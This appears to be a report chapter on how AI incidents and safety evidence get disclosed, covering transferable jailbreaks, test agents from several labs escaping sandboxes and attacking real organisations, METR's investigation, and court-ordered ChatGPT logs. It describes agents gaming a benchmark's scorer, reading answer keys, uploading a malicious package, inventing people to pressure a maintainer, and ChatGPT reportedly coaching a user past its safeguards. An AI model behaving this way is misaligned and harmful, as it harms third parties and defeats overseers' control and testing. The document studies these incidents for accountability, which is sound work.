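When a flaw affects one product, its developer can follow ordinary coordinated disclosure. A prompt that works on many models is harder to handle, because no single company can fix it. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used freely available models to generate text that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. The text also worked on commercial models they had not used to create it, with success rates from about 2% for Claude 2 to 88% for GPT-3.5. They warned the companies before publishing. A developer could block those strings, but anyone could use the published method to generate more.

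The hidden instruction in the clinic example probably belongs in this group, so other developers should receive its exact wording soon after the general warning. The public can wait longer, but not indefinitely, because outsiders will want to check whether the developers' defences work.

Reports of incidents involving biological instructions can often omit the dangerous details and remain useful. Suppose a model refuses twice, then explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous because the user claims to work at a vaccine laboratory. If the published report replaces the answer with a placeholder, engineers elsewhere can learn from the refusals, the false claim and the point at which the model complied. Someone with biological expertise still has to read the original answer, because a usable method calls for a different response from a wrong answer that sounds confident. The H5N1 dispute suggests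 appointing these experts before an incident happens.

Leaked test answers can make a benchmark (a standard test of what models can do) useless. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote new questions to match a popular public mathematics test. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models showed little difference, so publishing a test doesn't always make it useless.

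This risk arose in the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI's agents read the answer key to ExploitGym on Hugging Face's servers while they were taking it. ExploitGym is a set of roughly 900 tests of whether an AI can turn a known bug into a working attack. A complete transcript could contain the answers, but an editor can cut them and keep the safety-relevant fact that the agents looked for them.

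### Reporting a flaw that several companies share

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and more than 30 colleagues from security, machine learning, law and policy, adapts coordinated disclosure to AI. The paper argues that AI companies lag far behind the software industry in handling reports from outsiders, and makes three proposals:

- Researchers would use a standard report form and agreed rules of conduct, so that a company can reproduce the problem and judge its urgency.
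- Companies would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not only security holes, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith.
- A shared system would pass each report to every company that might have the same flaw, as well as to others it could affect.

The shared system would give developers the explicit warning channel that the American state AI laws lack. But each additional recipient could leak the information, a risk the PHP case illustrates. A coordinator could reduce this risk by first sending a short description, then releasing the working prompt only to companies that confirm they have an affected system.

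The other difficulty is the volume of reports. The PHP Foundation says that between 1 July and mid-October its security team published 15 flaws but also handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. An AI coordinator might receive far more reports, since anyone can type a prompt and complain about the answer. A standard form should make it quicker to reject weak reports, but nobody has yet tested the whole proposal at scale.

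### When safety filters block the investigators

Restrictions on dangerous content can also hinder the people investigating an attack. After the July breach, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first sent the material to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* identifies the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier version of Opus.

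Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers. The model helped the team reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company.

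Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost, and it says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. The delay may have been short, because the company had the expertise and hardware to run a large model itself, which a clinic or small regulator probably wouldn't have. Removing the attack commands might have gotten the log past the filters, but somebody would first have had to find them among 17,000 events, and the company wanted the models for that kind of work. AI providers could instead verify incident investigators in advance and relax the filters for them. Until they do, anyone who receives unredacted attack logs should have a suitable model ready to run on their own machines.

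## What AI laboratories published and withheld in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published accounts of AI agents that attacked real computer systems during security tests. No law clearly required the AI companies to publish anything, so these accounts show what organisations release when the choice is mostly theirs. The organisations admitted some embarrassing mistakes but mostly withheld full transcripts, details of how they train models and the names of victims.

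The accounts also contain direct evidence that laboratories can learn about safety from each other's disclosures. After OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic searched its own test logs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. The two it managed to reach before publishing had not noticed the break-ins.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, and Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, and AISI published its *Incident Report* on 4 August. On 26 August, OpenAI published a full report on the Hugging Face breach, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a separate one. Anthropic published a longer analysis of its own incidents in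 September.

| Publisher and date | Released | Withheld | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | Account of three incidents | Victims' names; transcripts, except one promised for later | Protecting the victims |
| AISI, 4 August | Summary and technical report, naming the models | Names of the targeted project and people, at least in the summary | None in the summary |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Account of the breach and of missed warnings | Exact prompt; code; name of one affected service | None for the prompt |
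| METR and Redwood, 26 August | Analysis with excerpts from agents' messages and reasoning | Most of the raw reasoning; some details of training | OpenAI's intellectual property |
| Anthropic, September | A fourth incident; one transcript; results of experiments | Other transcripts | Protecting the victims, as in July |

### What OpenAI admitted and left out

OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not realise this for a week. On 17 July, after learning of Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted the company only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a security alert prompted an investigation in which OpenAI's staff found files containing Hugging Face credentials. When they warned Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name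 of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face's public notice, but the two companies established the connection by comparing details in private. These included credentials and server names, which neither company would have wanted to publish during an investigation.

OpenAI's August report is frank about the warnings its staff had missed:

- **26 May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
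- **27 June.** A security alert led staff to a test whose agents were misusing an internal software store. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- **5 July.** After the store crashed, staff found signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and made repairs.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed its security tests. The events that led to the Hugging Face breach began the next day.

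OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Another laboratory could use this list to check whether its own on-call staff know when to stop a test. OpenAI published these facts even though they were embarrassing, which counts in favour of voluntary disclosure, but it did so after a victim had gone public and while journalists and other AI companies were demanding answers.

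Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's 37-page report did not include the prompt its researchers gave the agents, any code, or the more disturbing messages that its staff had shown at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. (OpenAI does quote one short note that an agent left in May.) Hugging Face's technical account was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

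The prompt is probably the most important of these omissions. METR partly fills the gap by explaining that the instructions allowed agents to use only one specified weakness and said they would fail if they took another route. But the exact wording can matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends giving a model an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about its surroundings ("You do not have internet access"). Anthropic had made such a claim in its own tests, and it was false. Other developers can't compare OpenAI's wording with theirs unless they see the prompt. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about the prompt, and publishing it seems unlikely to help an attacker much.

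### The terms of METR's investigation

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
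- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they take active steps to hide what they were doing?
- Did separate agents collaborate significantly?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the period. By its account, a model first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June, the first day of the period, and the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July, the final day.

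Under these terms, the investigators did not study several things that other developers would want to know: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how the company had handled the incident. Almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore provides no independent check of OpenAI's account of the missed warnings.

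The end date also made the evidence harder to check. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control of OpenAI's systems to edit or delete messages fairly easily. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed much, but could not rule it out because it had no transcripts from that last week.

The investigators had extensive access within the agreed period. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning text, more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and answers from nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use it either.

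OpenAI had at first supplied only about 285 transcripts. After the investigators said in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back to read a much larger one. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each, and concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good way to check evidence that a company selects itself, but it requires two separate records of the same events.

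Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, do most of the reading after OpenAI switched off safety filters that had interfered. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR warns that the model made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could have deliberately misled the investigators, although they saw no sign of this.

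Publishing all 1,300 transcripts would therefore not be enough for most outsiders to understand the breach, because few would have the resources to analyse them. It would still let teams with other models look for errors that GPT-5.6 Sol had made or missed.

### Redactions and paraphrased reasoning

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. In return, the first page carries a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes a redaction. This is much better than an unexplained gap, because someone who has seen the original vouches for the edited version.

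Most of the noted redactions concern reasoning text. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages word for word. OpenAI allowed only thirty such quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They put each paraphrase in curly brackets and used angle brackets where they weren't sure what the agent had meant.

Two passages from the start of the story show the difference between quoting and paraphrasing. In a verbatim one, an agent that has found the message board exclaims "OH MY GOD!" In a paraphrased one, an agent notes that it can see traces of other users and that this is important. The paraphrase is enough to explain what the agent did next, but a reader can't judge the agent's tone or question the investigators' interpretation. It helps that METR wrote the paraphrases and not OpenAI, but OpenAI commented on drafts, and METR changed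 some of the report's emphasis and tone in response.

OpenAI also removed some figures, part of one agent's name, and information about how it had trained and used the research model. The training information is probably the greatest loss, because other developers would like to know whether they are training their models in the same way. OpenAI disclosed in its report that it trained the model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, but not how it did so.

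METR praised OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts at an early stage and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB's crash investigators don't have this conflict because they don't need an airline's invitation.

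The investigators nevertheless found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Earlier news reports had commonly described the breach as an attempt to steal the answers to the ExploitGym test, but the agents had worked out how to produce those answers within hours of finding each other.

Fixing the test might have removed the agents' motive to cheat, but moving the answers somewhere safer would not have. The test's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the required way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. The investigators could establish the motive because they read what the agents wrote to each other and to themselves. From a log of commands alone, they could have seen the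 break-in but not why the agents did it.

### Anthropic's first account and its corrections

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It examined 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access, and by the next day it had found three incidents. In each one, Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left a connection open. Claude then broke into real organisations while looking for its fictional target. Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the victims on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

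In that account, Anthropic named Irregular and two of the three models (the third was an unnamed research model), and described its own lapses in monitoring. It withheld the victims' names and most of the transcripts to protect the organisations affected. Anthropic promised to release one "lightly redacted" transcript within a week, and the September analysis links to it. The transcript records a run in which Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of software for the Python programming language.

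Anthropic did not name the package in July. Outsiders have tried to identify it, but nobody has confirmed their guesses. Anthropic did disclose that the package was online for about an hour and that 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. As with Tesla's crash filings, such details could be enough to find a match. Leaving them out would have hidden the scale of the harm, so Anthropic was probably right to include them.

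In September Anthropic corrected or added to its first account in several ways:

| Subject | Account of 30 July | Account in September |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | Three, the earliest in April | Four, the earliest in January |
| Most serious harm to a victim's data | Access to several hundred rows in a database | Bulk download of user data, and deletion of records |
| Cause | Closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models | Also biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
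| Research model's decision to stop its attack | A reason for cautious optimism | Perhaps luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode |

All of these changes made the incidents look worse. Anthropic explains that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. A company can reasonably publish early and correct itself later, and the NTSB also issues a preliminary report long before its final one. But readers may act on the first version. A laboratory that read only the July account might have checked its network settings but not its models.

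The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing material for METR to review. While collecting it in August, Anthropic noticed a set of transcripts that the AI agent used in the first search had missed. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic needed experiments as well as rereading to correct the diagnosis. In the PyPI run, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted the model from different points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief was therefore a poor explanation of the attack.

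Anthropic published the transcript of the incident that worried it most, which lets others check this argument against what the model wrote. Repeating the experiment also requires access to the model, which METR did not have for the main model at OpenAI.

METR's agreement to investigate the Anthropic incidents looks broader than its terms at OpenAI. It covers transcripts outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information. The initial period is eight weeks, but Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it needs. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October and November are separate.

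### The UK institute's report

On 28 July 2026 AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. It had been testing seven models on security challenges, with the developers' filters switched off and internet access deliberately left on. Some agents had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, one tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI warned GitHub, which hosted the project, and then published its report a week after the discovery.

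AISI's figures are unusually informative because it gives the number of runs for the two models involved. Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The gap may reflect a real difference between the models, but the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Readers also cannot compare these rates with Anthropic's handful of cases in 141,006 runs, because AISI's agents had open internet access by design and most of Anthropic's presumably had none.

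AISI had less to protect than the companies because it does not sell models and had not trained these ones, so it could name both developers' products without revealing any commercial secret of its own. It still risked its reputation by reporting its own errors. It had not built real-time monitoring for the test, some tasks wrongly implied there was no legitimate solution, and it had not reconsidered open internet access as models became more capable. It has started to audit its past tests for similar behaviour and plans a review by METR.

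### How the disclosures changed other laboratories' work

The clearest case of learning is Anthropic's search. Its first benefit to victims was that three organisations could repair systems that Claude had broken into, and at least two of them would not otherwise have known that they needed to. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search, and a company has little reason to give a competitor undeserved credit. Anthropic needed only OpenAI's public statement that models had escaped from a test and attacked a real company, not transcripts, code or the name of the flaw.

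The more detailed publications from OpenAI and AISI allowed Anthropic to build simulations of their incidents. Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, and tested it in the simulations. The model tended to break out of its simulated environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the idea that careless training contributes to such incidents. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for sharing the details publicly.

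Anthropic also changed how it runs tests. Its own incidents had involved an open connection, but OpenAI's agents had broken through a closed one, and Anthropic says this persuaded it to strengthen the containment of its test environments as well. It now blocks suspected escape attempts in real time. It asks outside testers to state what is off limits and to confirm that every task has a solution.

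The last of these measures addresses a pattern that appears across the accounts. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, some of AISI's tasks wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, and in at least two of Anthropic's incidents Claude looked elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target. An impossible task does not fully explain the behaviour, since AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved when they had everything they needed. But three organisations reported the same circumstance within six weeks, and readers could notice it from just a plain description of each test.

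However, publication did not prevent the next incident. AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. By 24 July, Anthropic also knew that Mythos 5 had attacked a real company during a test. In its July account, Anthropic says it warned Irregular, the victims and PyPI, but does not mention warning any other organisation that was testing the model. If Anthropic had privately warned AISI on 24 July, AISI might have cut off internet access, although it had allowed the access on purpose and might have kept it.

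It is also too early to say whether incidents have become rarer. In a simulation based on its own incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, each did so about 30% of the time. The newer rate is much lower but still high, and models may behave differently when the victims are real.

### System cards, misuse reports and risk reports

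Laboratories also publish safety information when nothing has gone wrong. A system card accompanies a new model and describes how the model performed in tests. Misuse reports describe people a company caught using its models for fraud, hacking or propaganda, usually in short case studies without the full conversations. A risk report gives a company's argument that its models are safe enough to use.

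System cards did not give enough warning of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic's earlier cards had described milder forms of the same faults. In one business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices, although it had previously called the practice unethical. But Anthropic says its tests before release did not reveal how severe the problem was. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. Developers can use incident evidence to identify tests they had not thought of.

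Risk reports rely more on confidential material. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had redacted text that would make misuse easier, and commercially sensitive text when the public benefit did not justify releasing it. The second standard is more generous than FOIA's Exemption 4 because it considers the public benefit, but Anthropic applies it to its own report. Anthropic said it would show the redacted text to staff and some outside reviewers and ask them whether each removal was appropriate, which gives readers some protection against self-serving cuts.

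A company can also withhold evidence by only summarising it, without the visible redactions that would show readers where something is missing. In March METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the passages that Anthropic was removing from the public version. When METR reviewed a risk report from February, it had no specific redactions to assess, but the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic only summarised, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

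METR's access to Anthropic grew during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions. Five days before the review, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial information, such as how much computing power it uses. Evaluators would see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

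The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with research.

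METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety argument, and it fits with chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to remove the information, because it would help competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

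METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated how much progress was speeding up. Readers of the public report could not have made that comparison, and Anthropic let METR publish an unflattering result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review concerned the speed of research, not an incident, but it shows what outside reviewers can achieve with access to private material and permission to publish their findings.

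The weakness of the arrangement is that readers have to trust METR's interpretation. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and that its own researchers were very uncertain about it. Chan and Huamani report that they disagreed among themselves. Other experts might interpret the same data differently, but they don't have access to it.

A few weeks before that assessment, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators who had worked at OpenAI's offices in the summer, made a broader case for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Financial auditors can check accounts against agreed rules, but AI evaluators are still helping to work out what the rules should be,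 and other researchers need to see the evidence to take part.

Her argument is strongest for evidence that experts interpret differently, such as a model's reasoning before it attacks a real company, and weaker for a training method that would let a competitor build a more powerful model sooner. METR's November assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so other researchers at least know what to ask for.

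## User conversations as evidence in lawsuits and police investigations

METR could read OpenAI's transcripts because OpenAI invited it, but a court can order the company to disclose them. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to newspapers and authors who are suing it over copyright. Families and governments are also suing to find out what ChatGPT told people who later killed themselves or others.

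Most of this evidence stays out of public view. Opposing lawyers read it under secrecy rules, and everyone else mainly sees the passages that one side chose to include in a court filing or that reached a journalist.

### How a court obtains what a company won't publish

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The evidence must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the demand must be proportionate to the needs of the case. If a company refuses, its opponent can ask the judge to order it to comply. If the company disobeys that order, the judge can sanction it, for example by making it pay the other side's costs, stopping it from using certain evidence, or treating a disputed fact as proven. Lawyers can also question the company's representatives under oath.

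A company that produces records in discovery gives them to its opponents, not to the public, and a protective order limits who may read them and for what purpose. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), only the newspaper's outside lawyers and their hired consultants would see the conversations, and the Times could not make them public outside the court process. This resembles vetted access, except that a judge sets the terms and the readers work for the company's opponents. A consultant who found a dangerous medical answer in the files normally couldn't show it to another AI developer.

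Evidence can become public later if a party files it with the court or uses it at trial and the judge doesn't seal it. Even then, the parties often black out the most interesting parts. For example, the public copy of a July 2026 motion against OpenAI omits much of the sworn testimony that the motion relies on.

### The dispute over 20 million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the court later combined the case with other copyright suits. In May 2024 the news organisations asked for ChatGPT conversations related to their work, to find out how often the chatbot reproduced it. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search its logs because it stored them in compressed form, and that the parties would need a sample.

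The news organisations and OpenAI spent much of 2025 arguing about the number of conversations. The news organisations proposed 1.4 billion, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI says these are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The news organisations chose them from a list that showed details such as the date but not the contents.

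In October 2025 OpenAI objected to handing over the whole sample of 20 million conversations. It proposed to search them for the plaintiffs' names and for matching strings of words, and to produce only the conversations it found. Software would sort the rest into categories of use, so that nobody on the other side would have to read them. The plaintiffs had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the conversations were directly relevant, or about 200 to 1,200.

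Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's *Order* of 7 November required OpenAI to produce the full sample after removing identifying details. She noted that a California court had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire 5-million-record sample in another copyright case. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered those records voluntarily, so the California judge never had to weigh users' privacy against a forced release. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI also argued that courts don't allow plaintiffs suing Google to search the private emails of millions of Gmail users. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern a pretext for withholding evidence.

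Wang refused to reconsider on 3 December, and OpenAI took its objections to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. The table lists the main arguments in OpenAI's brief to Stein (OpenAI, 2025) with the two judges' answers.

| OpenAI's objection | Judges' answer |
|---|---|
| More than 99.99% of the conversations don't involve the plaintiffs' work | They show how people use ChatGPT, which matters to OpenAI's own defence of "fair use" (lawful copying without permission) |
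| Removing names leaves private details such as illnesses, finances and source code | The smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order together give enough protection |
| A protective order doesn't stop the first disclosure, as an appeals court said in a 2010 case about wiretaps | That case involved secret and possibly illegal recordings, whereas users gave their words to OpenAI voluntarily |
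| A search would intrude less | OpenAI cited no case that requires a judge to choose the least burdensome method |

The judges' point about relevance is convincing because a company that defends its product by describing how millions of people use it can't easily withhold all records of that use from its opponent. Data Privacy and Security Insider adds that a company that runs the search itself controls the tools and the matching rules, so its opponent can't check whether the results are complete.

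Their answer on privacy is weaker. Users choose to tell a chatbot about an illness, but few would expect a newspaper's consultants to read the conversation. The users were not in court to object, and tests have shown that removing names doesn't reliably hide who is speaking. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's chatbot logs. But Stein was reviewing Wang's decision only for clear legal or factual errors. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

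### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI had delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, while its objections were pending. It had used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. The News Plaintiffs (2026), who moved for sanctions in July, say that Wang called the result "unusable" at a hearing. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence and about 20 months after the original request. The plaintiffs say that even this version hides some of their own names and web addresses, which they need for their searches.

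The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million of the conversations they had selected, mostly because it had deleted the originals. Wang had ordered the company in May 2025 to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI fought that order because it covered conversations that users had chosen to erase, and says it eventually restored users' control. A duty to keep everything overrides a user's wish to delete a confession. But the conversations people delete are probably not typical, and a safety inquiry that sampled only the rest could miss many of the most serious failures.

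The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI repeatedly told the court it had no tool for searching its logs, and that a company witness contradicted this under oath in April 2026. Wang had ordered a second round of questioning because the witness was poorly prepared for the first. The company denies obstructing the case. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on providing evidence.

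In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, dating from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs say OpenAI then told them that the largest set, of 78 million conversations, had been on a computer set up for their inspection since April 2025, which would mean they had access to it for a year without knowing what it was.

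### What a copyright case can show about safety evidence

This case shows that a court can make an AI company produce millions of ordinary conversations, even when the company objects that this would violate its users' privacy. The case was not about safety, and nobody was looking for dangerous advice. The protective order also prevents the people reading the conversations from publishing any they find.

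It also shows why a random sample can be more informative than a search. If a chatbot gives a certain kind of dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of 20 million should contain about 200 examples, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14%. The sample also contains conversations in which the chatbot handled similar questions well, so researchers can compare the two. Collections of complaints and public databases of car crashes or device failures have neither advantage. For a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, the sample would probably contain only about two examples, and researchers would need a targeted search or reports from users.

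Few safety researchers could afford to obtain a sample of user conversations through a lawsuit. O'Brien reports in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI* that the Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse-detection systems identified a ChatGPT account belonging to a young woman in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police, because it judged the activity to be below its threshold for doing so. On 10 February 2026 the woman, by then 18, killed two members of her family at home, six people at the local secondary school, and then herself.

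OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting and disclosed the earlier ban. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that Canadian officials then summoned the company's safety team and threatened regulation, and that OpenAI promised to tighten its safety measures and set up a direct line to the police. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not having alerted the police sooner. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

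Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed 30 more in the first week of September, according to The New York Times (2026), which is also suing OpenAI. Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province sued on 21 September, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the killings (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

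That assertion is still an allegation. Whether it is true depends on what the woman had written by June, what else the police knew about her and what they could lawfully have done eight months before the attack. The conversations would help to establish what she had written, but the attorney general said when announcing the suit that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province sued in California, where it can demand them through discovery.

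A Canadian regulator has also met resistance. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation, and OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). At the end of October, the commissioner was still investigating and had not yet ruled on OpenAI's conduct.

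Parts of the conversations have reached the public anyway. The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the woman how to get around its own safeguards when she wanted information about violent scenarios. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) gave Canadian readers an account of the exchanges in November. If the reporting is accurate, other developers can test whether their models also refuse a request and then help the user rephrase it. But readers can't tell how often this happened or how ChatGPT responded the rest of the time. No complete transcript appears to be public yet, but more of the record may come out because OpenAI has since lost a court bid to keep the logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

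### Warning police, informing investigators and publishing

OpenAI faced at least three decisions about disclosure in the Tumbler Ridge case, and a company could reasonably choose to disclose in one and decline in another. Public debate tends to treat them as a single decision.

| | Warning police | Informing investigators | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent an attack | Establish what happened and who is responsible | Let others learn from the failure |
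| What readers need | The user's identity, and why the company fears violence | The full relevant history, with dates and account details | What the system did wrong and how staff responded |
| What the company can leave out | Most of the conversation | Very little | Names, unrelated messages and harmful instructions |
| Main risk | Police confront a harmless person | Officials use the records for other purposes | Distress to families, identification of bystanders, imitation |

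The hard part of warning police is deciding where to set the threshold, because one strict enough to exclude harmless users will also miss some people who go on to kill. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that more than a billion people use its models each week. If a detection system wrongly flagged one user in a million each week, and the company passed on every case, police would receive about 1,000 false alarms a week. Many would concern novelists, frightened people or teenagers making dark jokes.

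Other AI companies have to set the same threshold. They probably need the Tumbler Ridge conversations less than they need to know what OpenAI's rule was in June 2025, what its reviewers saw, and which part of the rule the account failed to meet. OpenAI could publish most of this without quoting the woman's messages. But victims' lawyers need the original messages, because they have to prove that the reviewers' judgement was unreasonable.

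### Who chooses the excerpts

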